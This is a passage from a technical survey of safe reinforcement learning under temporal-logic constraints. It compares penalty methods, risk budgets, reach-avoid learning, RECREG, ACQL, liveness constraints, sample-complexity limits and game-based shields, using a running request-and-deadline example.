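A large enough penalty can also enforce a hard constraint without a changing multiplier. *Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reinforcement Learning* (Miller et al., 2024) proves that modifying the reward is enough to ensure hard safety if a safe policy exists.

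In a finite MDP, including the penalty in the reward makes the problem unconstrained, so some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state. There are only finitely many such policies, so the discounted probability that an unsafe one enters the error state has a positive lower bound. A large enough penalty therefore makes every unsafe policy worse than every safe one. The penalty doesn't affect the rewards of safe policies, so the learner still chooses the best of them.

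In the request example with RUSH, let B be the error state and C the penalty for breaking the machine. Choosing RUSH once earns 1 more than WORK. With probability 0.05, the agent pays C and also loses its future reward from WORK, which is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9. RUSH is therefore the worse choice if

$$0.05\,(C + 9) > 1, \quad\text{so}\quad C > 11$$

If RUSH broke the machine only once in a million attempts, C would have to be almost a million. To choose C, the designer therefore needs some idea of the smallest failure probability, which the winning-region algorithm doesn't require. Very large penalties are also a practical problem, because the learner's estimates then depend heavily on events it rarely encounters.

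The theorem doesn't help with a hard deadline in the request example, because no policy can meet the deadline with probability 1. A larger penalty, like a larger λ, only makes the agent try more times.

### Giving the agent a budget of risk

A risk budget limits the violation probability without a changing penalty. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a number q between 0 and 1 to each state. This number is the highest error probability the agent may still accept from that state, and it starts at the overall limit p.

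The method first computes β(s), the lowest probability of an error that any policy can achieve from state s. Each action in the augmented MDP then has two parts. The agent chooses what to do, possibly at random, and assigns a new level α(s′) to every possible next state. The shield enforces two conditions:

- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
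- Each new level α(s′) is at least β(s′), so the agent never promises a lower risk than it can deliver.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the error probability is at most p. The average level over all runs starts at p and can't increase. A run in the error state has level 1, because β is 1 there. If more than a fraction p of the runs were in the error state, the average level would exceed p.

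With p = 0.001 and k = 10 in the request example, β is 0.1ʲ when the agent has j actions left. The agent can choose WORK seven times while q stays at 0.001. With three actions left, another WORK would lead to a state where β is 0.01, which exceeds q, so the shield permits only SERVE. If SERVE succeeds, the agent reaches D, where the level is 0, and if it fails, the level rises to 0.01. The average is 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.001, as required. A second failure raises the level to 0.1, and a third leads to the error state, where the level is 1.

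For p = 0.005, the agent can randomise when it has three actions left. It chooses WORK with probability 4/9 and SERVE otherwise, then always chooses SERVE after that. This single policy has a miss rate of exactly 0.005, whereas the Lagrangian learner alternated between two policies.

The extra number also restores Bellman's principle, because the two situations in the counterexample are now different states. When a run starts in i with q = 0.125, assigning 0.2 to the risky branch leaves only 0.05 for j, where the shield then allows only a. A run that starts in j with q = 0.125 may choose b.

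Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards. The method needs the transition probabilities that affect safety, but it can learn the rewards. It also needs an upper bound on β. Ordinary value iteration approaches β from below, so stopping it early could leave the agent with a risk limit that it can't meet. They therefore use variants of value iteration that provide a reliable upper bound.

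*ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model. But it defines the budget as an expected discounted cost, so it still requires the same correction for late errors. Its two conditions on the budget also hold only approximately.

### Minima and maxima for continuous systems

A designer can often measure how close a continuous system is to failure or success. A spacecraft might be 2 metres from the dock and 0.1 metres per second below its speed limit. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) uses such measurements to learn whether a system can reach a target without failing on the way.

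They use two functions. Let l(s) be zero or negative exactly when s is in the target, and let g(s) be positive exactly when s is a failure. The value of a run is

$$\min_{t}\ \max\Bigl\{\,l(s_t),\ \max_{u\le t} g(s_u)\Bigr\}$$

For each step t, the inner part is zero or negative if the run is in the target at t and hasn't failed by then. The outer minimum takes the smallest of these values over all steps, so the overall value is zero or negative exactly when the run reaches the target before any failure.

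Suppose that on a three-step run, l is 3, 1 and −0.5, and g is −2, −1 and −3. The inner values are then 3, 1 and −0.5, so the run succeeds with a value of −0.5. If g were 0.5 at the second step, the inner values would be 3, 1 and 0.5. The run would fail even though it ends in the target, because the maximum at the third step still includes the 0.5 from the second.

To obtain a rule for learning, separate the first step from the rest. Stopping at the first step gives max{l(s), g(s)}. Continuing gives the larger of g(s) and the value of the next state. The agent takes the better option, so in a system without randomness the optimal value satisfies

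$$V(s) = \max\Bigl\{g(s),\ \min\bigl\{l(s),\ \min_a V(s')\bigr\}\Bigr\}$$

This equation alone doesn't distinguish waiting from arriving. Suppose the agent is permanently stuck in a state where l = 1 and g = −1. The value should be 1 because the agent never reaches the target. But the equation becomes V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, which any number from −1 to 1 satisfies. A learner could therefore converge to −1 and treat endless waiting as success.

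Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor to remove this ambiguity:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s),g(s)\} + \gamma\max\Bigl\{g(s),\ \min\bigl\{l(s),\ \min_a V(s')\bigr\}\Bigr\}$$

In the waiting state, V = (1 − γ) + γV, whose only solution is 1. With the discounted value, a failing state is never classified as a success, but a successful state can be misclassified if its route to the target is long. Suppose the target is n steps away, with l = 1 before it, l = −1 in it and g = −1 throughout. The value is then 1 − 2γⁿ, which is zero or negative only if γⁿ is at least 0.5. The target must therefore be within 6 steps when γ = 0.9, and within 68 when γ = 0.99. This implicit deadline disappears as γ approaches 1.

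The reach-avoid value doesn't include a separate reward, and the equation above assumes that each action has one definite outcome. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduces RESPO, which handles both a separate reward and random outcomes. RESPO learns the probability φ(s) that the current policy ever violates the constraint from state s. This probability is 1 in a violating state and otherwise the average of φ over the next states. Where some policy can avoid every violation, RESPO maximises reward while staying safe. Elsewhere, it aims to minimise the discounted sum of violations and return to the safe region if possible.

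RESPO specifies what the agent should do once it can no longer be certain of safety, which a hard constraint alone does not. But in the request example with a deadline, the agent is never certain of safety while the request is pending. If it followed RESPO's rule literally, it would choose SERVE immediately and give up all the reward from WORK. RESPO also doesn't include a target to reach, so a requirement that an event eventually happen needs a deadline before RESPO can enforce it.

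### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

Manganaris and colleagues' algorithm, Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), uses a task automaton to assign each step a margin, which is positive when the automaton's safety condition holds and negative when it doesn't. One neural network learns the expected future reward, and another learns the lowest margin expected in the rest of the run. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected lowest margin is above a limit, normally 0.

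The second network trains on the target

$$y = \gamma_c \min\{c,\ Q_c(s',a')\} + (1-\gamma_c)\,c$$

where c is the current margin and Q_c is the network's estimate for the next step. The discount factor γ_c approaches 1 during training, so the weight on the current margin alone gradually disappears. For finite MDPs, Manganaris and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the safety estimate learns fastest, the reward estimate more slowly and γ_c changes slowest of all.

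They tested ACQL on three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". Each training run had 5 million steps, and they repeated it with five random seeds. One baseline ends the run after a violation and the other charges a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step. On a task with one goal and one forbidden region, the success rates were:

| Robot | ACQL | Penalty of 1,000 | Ending the run |
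|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Ant | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

In a separate test, Manganaris and colleagues replaced the minimum with the usual discounted sum of costs. Average success on the tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of the four limits they tried for the sum. Their explanation is that a learner can more easily predict whether a run will ever become unsafe than predict its total cost.

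The results vary considerably between seeds. On a task where the constraint disappears after the first goal, the point mass succeeded in 60 per cent of runs with a standard deviation of 54.8 points, the spread that three perfect seeds and two complete failures would produce. In the task where the robot must visit two goals in an endless loop, one complete loop counted as success, so the test gives little evidence about whether the robot would continue indefinitely.

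The limit also applies to an average over runs. If the lowest margin is 1 on every safe run and −1 on every violating run, the average stays above 0 until half the runs violate the constraint. Keeping the violation rate below 0.001 would then require a limit of 0.998. A limit of 0 gives a hard constraint only if the environment has no randomness that could cause a violation.

### RECREG

RECREG trains two policies on the product MDP. A task policy maximises reward, and a backup policy minimises the probability of reaching the error state. At each step, a shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's proposed action and then following the backup policy. If this risk is at most a threshold ε_t, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the backup policy's action.

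The total violation probability stays below ε if the thresholds add up to no more than ε and the backup policy is safe enough from the start. For an episode of T steps, the designer can set each threshold to ε/T. For an endless run, the thresholds can shrink in proportion to 1/(t + 1)².

Equal thresholds are often too cautious. In the request example with k = 10 and ε = 0.001, each of the ten steps gets a threshold of 0.0001. The shield allows six steps of WORK and then requires SERVE, leaving four tries. The true miss probability is only 0.0001, and the reward is 4.7 instead of 5.2. Goodall and Belardinelli recommend deducting only the risk of an error at the next step and keeping the rest of the budget. WORK has no such risk until the last step, so the agent would keep the full 0.001 and make only three tries.

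RECREG has three modes. The exact mode uses the known transition probabilities and enforces the limit from the start of training. The model-based mode estimates these probabilities from experience, and the model-free mode learns the risk directly. The last two depend on a horizon within which any excessive risk becomes visible, and they need enough data before their estimates, and hence the shield, are reliable.

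When the shield rejects an action, the learner sets that action's value to zero. This discourages the task policy from proposing it again, but only if rewards are never negative, as the convergence theorem assumes. In one test environment, a simulated media buffer, every reward is 0 or −1, so a rejected action could have a higher value than a permitted one unless the implementation shifts the rewards.

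In one of the gridworld tasks, after the agent enters a certain kind of square, it has ten steps to reach another kind and stay there for two steps. The monitor has 22 states. The results below are averages over ten seeds. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods are standard constrained learners that limit the average cost.

| Method | Return | Share of episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a constraint | 32.7 | 0.000 |
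| RECREG, exact | 26.3 | 0.997 |
| RECREG, model-based | 23.2 | 0.996 |
| RECREG, mode not stated | 26.5 | 0.979 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 21.3 | 0.979 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19.1 | 0.968 |
| CPO | 11.3 | 0.974 |

The row without a stated mode is presumably the model-free one. Whether it passed depends on the threshold, which is 0.99 in the results but 0.975 in the description of the environment. Either way, it earned considerably more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian at the same level of safety.

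Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG's exact mode with probabilistic shielding on four tasks. RECREG got more reward on all four, including 26.3 against 19.0 on the deadline task. They attribute this to the larger action set in probabilistic shielding, where the agent must also choose a risk level for every possible next state. Probabilistic shielding preserves optimality in theory, so the difference reflects how hard the augmented problem is to learn.

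A larger test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The monitor required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Here RECREG predicted future observations with a neural network and estimated risk from 512 simulated continuations.

| Method | Return | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without a constraint | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 580 | 1.9 |
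| AMBS, an earlier shielding method | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 2,700 | 2.5 |

RECREG had the highest return but not the lowest violation rate, and its differences from AMBS are within the reported uncertainty. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this test, because every step had a fixed threshold of 0.01 and these thresholds add up to far more than 1 over a long game. With 512 samples, an estimated risk of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.004.

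The deadline makes the product MDP larger, but RECREG can reuse experience across timer readings. Since the monitor's rules are known, one observed move in the environment is enough to work out what would have happened at every other reading. In a gridworld test with a 22-state monitor, learning was much slower without this reuse. Learning was more stable with an extra incentive to return the monitor to its starting state, which for a deadline monitor is the state with the timer off.

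### Which methods accept a deadline monitor unchanged

RECREG works with an unmodified deadline monitor, and the gridworld and Seaquest experiments test this directly. Probabilistic shielding also works with one, since its error states can be those of any product MDP, but the designer must supply the transition probabilities. A Lagrangian learner needs only the monitor's state and a cost of 1 for each missed deadline.

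ACQL builds its own automaton from a temporal logic formula, so the designer would give it the deadline requirement instead of the finished monitor. The automaton would have a safety condition only at the last timer reading before the error, requiring q to hold at the next step. The learner would have to carry this information back through all the earlier readings. Manganaris and colleagues didn't test a task of this kind.

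Reach-avoid learning works with margins instead of error states, so the designer has to convert the error state into a margin. For a single request, g can be the timer reading minus (k − 0.5), which becomes positive exactly when the timer reaches k, and l can measure the distance to q. This doesn't enforce the full response property, because the value ignores everything after the first arrival at q, and a later request may go unanswered. The designer can instead drop l and require only that g never become positive, since the timer already records whether each request is still waiting.

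A fixed deadline on an endless stream of requests remains a problem for all of these methods. The learner will almost certainly miss a deadline eventually, so RECREG's condition on the backup policy fails and no risk budget below 1 is feasible. The designer again needs a limit per horizon or per request.

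## What happens when no deadline is set

If the designer can't accept any deadline, they can keep the original requirement and look for the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that reach D with probability 1. In the request example, there is no best policy among them.

### Why there is no best policy

Suppose the agent chooses WORK for n steps and then SERVE until it succeeds. For every n, it reaches D almost surely, and its discounted reward is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

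| Steps of WORK before serving | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 9.9 |
| endless | 10 |

The rewards approach 10, but the agent earns exactly 10 only if it never serves the request.

More complicated policies can't reach 10 either. Take any policy that reaches D almost surely, and let J be its reward. At some step it must have a positive chance of choosing SERVE, which earns nothing, so J is below 10. If the agent chooses WORK once before following this policy, the new policy still reaches D almost surely, and its reward is 1 + 0.9J, which is greater than J because J is below 10. So for every policy that meets the requirement, there is a better one that chooses WORK once first.

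A deadline prevents this because the agent can't postpone SERVE beyond step k. Hard safety constraints don't have this problem, since an optimal policy always exists when they are feasible.

Zeitler and colleagues use a similar three-state example to prove that an optimal policy may not exist under liveness constraints. Their example also shows that policies that take one fixed action in each state can do badly. In the request example, such a policy must choose SERVE in P to meet the requirement, so it earns 0. The agent needs either memory or randomness to get close to 10.

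### Getting close to the limit

For any ε above 0, Zeitler and colleagues show how to construct a policy that meets the requirement with probability 1 and earns within ε of the limit:

1. Restrict the MDP to its winning region.
2. Find the policy with the highest discounted reward there, ignoring the liveness requirement.
3. Find a policy that reaches the required event almost surely from every state in the region.
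4. Follow the policy from step 2 for k steps, then switch permanently to the one from step 3.

In the version of the example with RUSH, step 1 removes RUSH, step 2 yields endless WORK, and step 3 yields SERVE. The delay is harmless because the agent never leaves the winning region, so it can still reach D almost surely after any finite delay.

The policy from step 2 earns at least as much as any policy that meets the requirement, since all of those stay in the winning region too. If rewards are never negative and r_max is the largest reward for one step, switching after k steps loses at most

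$$\frac{\gamma^k\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

This shrinks geometrically, so k only has to grow in proportion to log(1/ε). The construction takes polynomial time and extends to any omega-regular requirement through a product with a suitable automaton.

The agent needs a counter to know when to switch. Zeitler and colleagues also prove that a randomised stationary policy can do just as well without one. They use a standard conversion that sets the probability of each action in a state to

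$$\frac{\text{expected discounted number of times the agent takes the action there}}{\text{expected discounted number of visits to the state}}$$

For the policy that works for ten steps, dividing 0.38 uses of SERVE by 6.90 visits to P gives a probability of about 0.056. An agent that chooses SERVE with this probability at every step earns the same 6.5. The harder part of the proof is showing that the converted policy still meets the liveness requirement. It does because it gives a positive probability to every action the original policy ever takes in a state, so it can't get trapped in a set of states that the original would leave.

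If the agent chooses SERVE with probability x at each step, its reward is (1 − x)/(0.1 + 0.81x). With x = 0.01, it earns about 9.2. But the randomised agent takes much longer to serve the request than an agent with a counter that earns the same reward:

| Distance from the limit of 10 | Steps of WORK with a counter | Average time to reach D | Probability of SERVE without a counter | Average time to reach D |
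|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 23 steps | 1.2% | 92 steps |
| 0.1 | 44 | 45 steps | 0.11% | 1,000 steps |
| 0.01 | 66 | 67 steps | 0.011% | 10,100 steps |

The difference comes from discounting. The randomised agent sometimes serves the request early, when giving up WORK loses the most discounted reward, so it has to make early service very unlikely. That also makes SERVE unlikely later, when giving up WORK would lose almost no discounted reward.

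In either case, the designer has to choose ε instead of a deadline. A smaller ε means a longer wait, and the requirement doesn't specify how small ε should be.

### Turning the requirement into a penalty

The construction above needs a complete model of the environment. For learners without one, Zeitler and colleagues reduce the problem to ordinary reward maximisation in a modified MDP that counts steps. After a certain step, each visit to a target state has a small probability ξ of moving the run to a "success" copy of the environment. If the run hasn't moved there by step m, the agent receives a large penalty.

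An agent could exploit this by serving requests until it reaches the success copy and then ignoring them. The theorem therefore compares only policies that stop depending on the step count after the first k steps and act the same way in the success copy as they did before reaching it. If such a policy keeps returning to the target states before success, it also keeps returning to them afterwards.

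As with hard safety constraints, the right penalty size depends on the smallest probabilities in the environment, which a model-free learner doesn't know.

In their experiments, Zeitler and colleagues used a simpler formula. With T as the episode length, the penalty was

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T}$$

For the aircraft tasks, r_max was 1, γ was 0.995 and T was 400, so the penalty was about 1,485. Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalty is 200, which is the highest return an agent could get even in an endless run. An agent therefore never gains from certain failure. But a 1 per cent chance of failure lowers the expected return by only 2, which an agent might accept for a larger gain, so the formula doesn't guarantee success with probability 1.

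In the aircraft tasks, the agent follows a leading aircraft and chooses between an experimental controller and a safe one. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in which it uses the experimental controller. It must also reach a target region without getting too close to the leader, and the second task adds obstacles. In the third task, two aircraft must each visit the same region infinitely often while staying apart.

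The table gives the share of steps with the experimental controller, followed by the share of episodes that met every requirement. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | One aircraft | One aircraft with obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a safety penalty only | 78% / 2% | 94% / 20% | 99% / 0% |
| PPO with both penalties | 53% / 100% | 89% / 100% | 59% / 100% |
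| SAC with both penalties | 49% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| CPO | 41% / 100% | 24% / 0% | 23% / 12% |

PPO mostly ignored the target without the liveness penalty, but with it was the only method to succeed on all three tasks. SAC never sent the two aircraft towards the target, and Zeitler and colleagues suggest this may be due to too little exploration. CPO's results are harder to interpret because it trained on about 2 million steps instead of 8 million. Its cost limit was also 1, which would allow every episode to fail if a failed episode costs 1.

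These tests provide little evidence about requirements without a deadline. The agent could observe the elapsed time and had to reach the target before the episode ended, so the single-aircraft tasks in effect had a 400-step deadline. The evaluation also used 100 sampled starting conditions, and 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Another task was to move a satellite to a new orbit with as little thrust as possible. Random exploration almost never reached the orbit, so the penalty had to grow with the remaining distance. The best policy used 57 per cent more energy than the theoretical optimum, compared with 37 per cent more when another satellite was in the way. Zeitler and colleagues attribute the worse result on the easier task to large variation during training.

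### What a learner can guarantee from finite experience

Even when the only goal is to satisfy a temporal logic formula, a learner may be unable to guarantee that it has found a good policy. Yang and colleagues proved that such a guarantee is possible only if the formula's truth can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. The guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It also requires a bound on the number of samples that depends only on the formula, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

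The argument uses two environments, each with a start state and two absorbing states, a goal and a trap. In each environment, an action leads out of the start state with probability p and otherwise keeps the agent there.

| | Where action a leads | Where action b leads |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | goal | trap |
| Environment 2 | trap | goal |

The requirement is F goal. Always choosing a satisfies it with probability 1 in environment 1, and always choosing b does so in environment 2. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in.

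The two environments give the same chance of leaving the start state at each step, but the action that leads to the goal in one leads to the trap in the other. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching the goal in the two environments therefore add up to 1. So if ε is below 0.5, no policy can be within ε of the best in both.

Until the learner sees a transition out of the start state, its observations don't distinguish the environments. Any rule it uses to pick a policy must then be wrong at least half the time in one of them. After N samples, the probability that it has seen no such transition is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so in one of the environments it fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this at or below δ, it needs

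$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For δ = 0.05, this means at least 230 samples if p = 0.01 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Any N the designer fixes in advance is inadequate for some small enough p. A simulator that lets the learner test any action in any state doesn't remove the problem.

### Safety properties without a time limit

The same two environments show why the safety property G ¬trap has no such guarantee. Every run eventually leaves the start state, so avoiding the trap forever is the same as reaching the goal.

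The theorem also covers the deadline version of the response property, which requires an answer to every request within k steps. Suppose requests arrive only in the trap and never get an answer there. A run then satisfies the property exactly when it avoids the trap, so this safety property has no guarantee either.

A deadline for a single request that is present from the start does allow a guarantee. For requirements of this kind, Yang and colleagues derive a sufficient number of samples from an existing algorithm. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

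$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon}$$

where H is the number of steps that decide the formula, |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states in the product MDP. With |S| fixed, doubling H multiplies the first term by 8 and the second by 16. A longer deadline therefore gives the agent more time to act but can require much more training data.

Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair of environments for any formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Every such formula has a looping run whose outcome can still change after any number of repetitions. For F goal, the run stays away from the goal but could still reach it, and for G ¬trap, it stays safe but could still enter the trap. The start state repeats this loop, while the other two regions make its outcome permanent or reverse it.

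The theorem implies that the learner can't tell from its data alone whether it has seen enough, though learning may still succeed in a particular environment. Yang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm and found that the number of samples needed for a good policy rose as p fell. In the two-environment example, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and used up to 100,000 samples.

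### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Knowing a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability is enough to restore the guarantee. Learning a minimum damage budget also requires such a bound. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and others (2014) that works under this assumption. An algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) instead relies on knowing how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

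These assumptions have to come from knowledge of the environment, such as a machine's design limits. If the assumed lower bound is 0.01 but the true probability is 0.0001, the transition usually won't occur in a few hundred trials, and the data will contain no sign of the mistake.

Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. A method by Ashok and others (2019) stops after a given time and reports how far its policy may be from the best. That margin can be as large as 1, which gives no information.

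The designer can also change the meaning of the requirement. In geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps. If an operator has a 0.1 probability of expiring at each step, "eventually" means within about ten steps on average, so the requirement has a deadline of random length. Some related methods, such as adding an extra absorbing state to the product MDP, approach ordinary LTL as a parameter approaches a limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that a guarantee is possible for these methods if the parameter stays fixed.

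An algorithm by Voloshin and others (2022) minimises cost among the policies most likely to satisfy a formula. Under strong assumptions about the MDP, it returns, with high probability, a policy that is close to optimal in both cost and probability of satisfying the formula. Zeitler and colleagues object that this guarantee may be too weak for a hard constraint. If the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the algorithm may still return one that satisfies it with probability 0.99.

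### Ranking the requirement above reward

Lexicographic learning ranks objectives in a strict order, such as safety, then recurrence, then reward. A lower objective is used only to choose among policies that are equally good on all the higher ones.

In the example with RUSH, the safety objective is to never break the machine, which rules out RUSH. The next objective is to reach D, which rules out endless WORK. The remaining policies all satisfy both objectives with probability 1, so the agent chooses among them by reward. If the reward is discounted, each of these policies is again worse than another that serves the request later. Ranking the objectives stops the agent from trading the requirement for reward, but there is still no optimal policy.

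A strict order also can't express an acceptable level of risk. In *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) note that the lexicographic approach of Hahn and others (2023) can express only constraints that must hold almost surely. If the safest policy succeeds with probability 1, the order rejects a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9999, however much more reward it earns.

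Lexicographic learning is a poor match for deadlines. In the original request example with k = 10, always choosing SERVE gives the lowest miss probability, one in ten billion. A learner that ranks the deadline first must choose this policy and earn no reward, although accepting a miss probability of 0.001 would earn a reward of 5.2. Without a deadline, many policies satisfy the requirement with probability 1, so the learner has more freedom to increase its reward.

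When a learner estimates probabilities of success from samples, two policies with the same true probability will rarely have exactly equal estimates, so the learner has to treat small differences as ties. It may then treat a policy with a small real risk of failure as equal to one with none.

### Average reward

Average reward counts late rewards as much as early ones, so the agent no longer gains anything by postponing SERVE for a finite time. In the request example, every policy that almost surely reaches D has a long-run average of 0, because the agent earns nothing there. An optimal policy therefore exists, but serving at once and serving after a million steps are equally good.

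Kazemi and colleagues use average reward to learn what they call absolute liveness properties. A run that satisfies such a property still satisfies it if any finite sequence is added to the beginning. Examples include F q and GF q, which requires q to occur infinitely often.

The response property G(p → F q) is not an absolute liveness property. A run in which neither p nor q ever holds satisfies it, but adding a single p at the beginning creates a request that is never answered. The method can still apply if requests never stop arriving, because G(p → F q) is then equivalent to GF q. Kazemi and colleagues also point out that putting F in front of any formula gives an absolute liveness property. Here that gives FG(p → F q), which is weaker than the response property because it allows the agent to ignore a request if no more arrive.

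The method assumes that the MDP is communicating, so the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The request example doesn't qualify because the agent can't leave D, but it would qualify if a new request arrived after each service. Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to weakly communicating MDPs, which may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. Neither kind can contain both a dead end and a state from which the agent can keep satisfying the requirement. The method therefore suits environments where the agent can recover from every mistake and doesn't need to avoid dead ends.

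The product of a communicating MDP and an automaton is not always communicating. For example, the automaton for F goal ("eventually reach the goal") never returns to its initial state after the goal is reached. Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct a reward machine, a state machine that generates rewards, that keeps the product communicating. Absolute liveness makes it safe to discard the past, because if the rest of the run satisfies the requirement, the whole run does too.

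They use an algorithm called Differential Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(s, a) for each state and action and an estimate r̄ of the best possible average reward. After each step, it computes

$$\delta = r - \bar r + \max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

If δ is positive, the step went better than the current estimates predicted, so the algorithm raises both Q(s, a) and r̄ slightly. If δ is negative, it lowers them. To converge, the algorithm must use suitably shrinking step sizes and update every state-action pair infinitely often, without updating any pair disproportionately more than another. The equation for the optimal values must also have only one solution, up to an additive constant. These conditions guarantee the right result in the limit, but not after any fixed number of steps.

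Kazemi and colleagues report that the method reliably found optimal policies in a single uninterrupted run, even where earlier methods failed because their product MDPs weren't communicating. With regular restarts, its training time was competitive with that of the earlier methods.

They also consider a lexicographic problem, in which the agent maximises an average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the liveness property. In the request example, suppose a new request arrives after each service, the agent works for n steps on each request before choosing SERVE, and the run spends one step in D each time. The average reward is then about n/(n + 2.1), which is 0.83 for n = 10 and 0.96 for n = 50.

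The limit is 1, and here the agent can reach it by working for one step before serving the first request, two before the second, and so on. It answers every request with probability 1, and the share of time it spends on anything except WORK falls to zero. But the waits grow without bound, and the agent needs unlimited memory to keep count. With finite memory, it can get close to 1 but can't reach it while still answering every request.

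### Linear programming with omega-regular constraints

Wagner and colleagues maximise the probability of one omega-regular property, with no separate reward, while keeping the probability of another at or above a threshold p. In their first example, the agent chooses between two actions. Action a is always safe and reaches the target with probability 0.5. Action b is more likely to reach it, but leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If the run must be safe with probability at least 0.9, the best policy chooses b with probability 0.25, so that the run is unsafe with probability 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.1.

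For a known MDP, the method combines the environment with an automaton for each property and divides the product into maximal end components. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and keep returning to every state. It is maximal if no larger end component contains it. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in some end component, so the agent's long-run behaviour depends on which one it reaches and stays in.

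A linear program finds the best probabilities for these outcomes. Its variables are the probabilities of staying in each component to satisfy one property or the other, and of taking each exit. For every component, the probability of entering must equal the total probability of staying and leaving. The program maximises the probability of ending in a component that satisfies the objective, subject to the threshold on the constraint. This assumes a run can't return to a maximal end component after leaving it, which isn't true of every MDP. If an exit can lead back by chance, the exit variables must be expected numbers of exits instead of probabilities, and the balance for the starting component must include returns.

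In one worked example, action a leads with probability 0.75 to a component that can satisfy both the objective and the constraint, and with probability 0.25 to one that satisfies neither. Action b leads to a component that satisfies only the constraint. If the constraint must hold with probability at least 0.9, the agent can choose a with probability at most 0.4, since the probability of violating the constraint is then 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.1. The objective therefore holds with probability at most 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.3.

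Wagner and colleagues prove that if the constraint is feasible, an optimal policy always exists. One such policy chooses at random between two stationary policies at the start and then follows the chosen one forever. This random choice can be necessary. Suppose action a keeps the run in a marked state and action b takes it away permanently. The objective is to visit the marked state infinitely often, but the constraint requires the run to fail at this with probability at least 0.9. Under a stationary policy, any positive probability of choosing b makes b happen eventually, so the objective holds with probability either 0 or 1. Choosing at random at the start between always taking a and always taking b can make that probability 0.1, the most the constraint allows.

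If a response property only requires the agent to answer requests with probability 0.9, the agent may decide at the start of one run in ten that it will never answer, which could be undesirable. Requiring probability 1 rules this out, and an optimal stationary policy then exists. In the request example, every policy that reaches D with probability 1 is optimal for the objective F D, however long it waits.

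If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner estimates them from experience and solves the linear program for the estimated model. As long as it tries every action in every state infinitely often, the constraint violation and the distance from the optimum almost surely go to zero. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no finite-sample guarantee is possible, since even the unconstrained version doesn't have one.

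Another approach translates the problem into a constrained average-reward problem. Translating each property separately can fail. For example, a run can visit two states infinitely often by alternating between them, but a separate reward machine for each state may give full reward only if the run eventually stays in that state. The agent then can't get full reward from both machines, although it can satisfy both properties.

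To avoid this, Wagner and colleagues add actions with which the agent declares the end component it intends to stay in. If that component can satisfy both properties, the agent can earn both rewards there. They prove that an optimal policy for the translated problem is also optimal for the original one. But the reward machines must record every transition seen so far, so the number of possible machine states can grow exponentially with the number of transitions in the environment. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how large an environment either method can handle.

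## Shields that make an event eventually happen

RECREG and probabilistic shielding keep the probability of an error under a limit. The original shield rules out errors completely, whatever the environment does, and can enforce a deadline without modification. An event with no deadline needs a different design, because a shield that intervenes only when it has to would never intervene.

### The safety game

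Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The game combines two state machines:

- The specification automaton is a monitor for the requirement.
- The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment. It describes which observations may follow each action, without their probabilities, and it must include everything the environment can really do.

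A game state consists of one state from each machine. In every round, the environment chooses any observation that the abstraction allows, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the monitor never enters its error state. A standard algorithm finds the states from which the agent can always win:

1. Delete the error states.
2. Delete every state where the environment can choose an observation that leaves the agent only actions leading to deleted states.
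3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to delete.

The remaining states are the game's winning region. This region differs from the winning region of an MDP because the game treats every chance event as an opponent's move. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game in this region.

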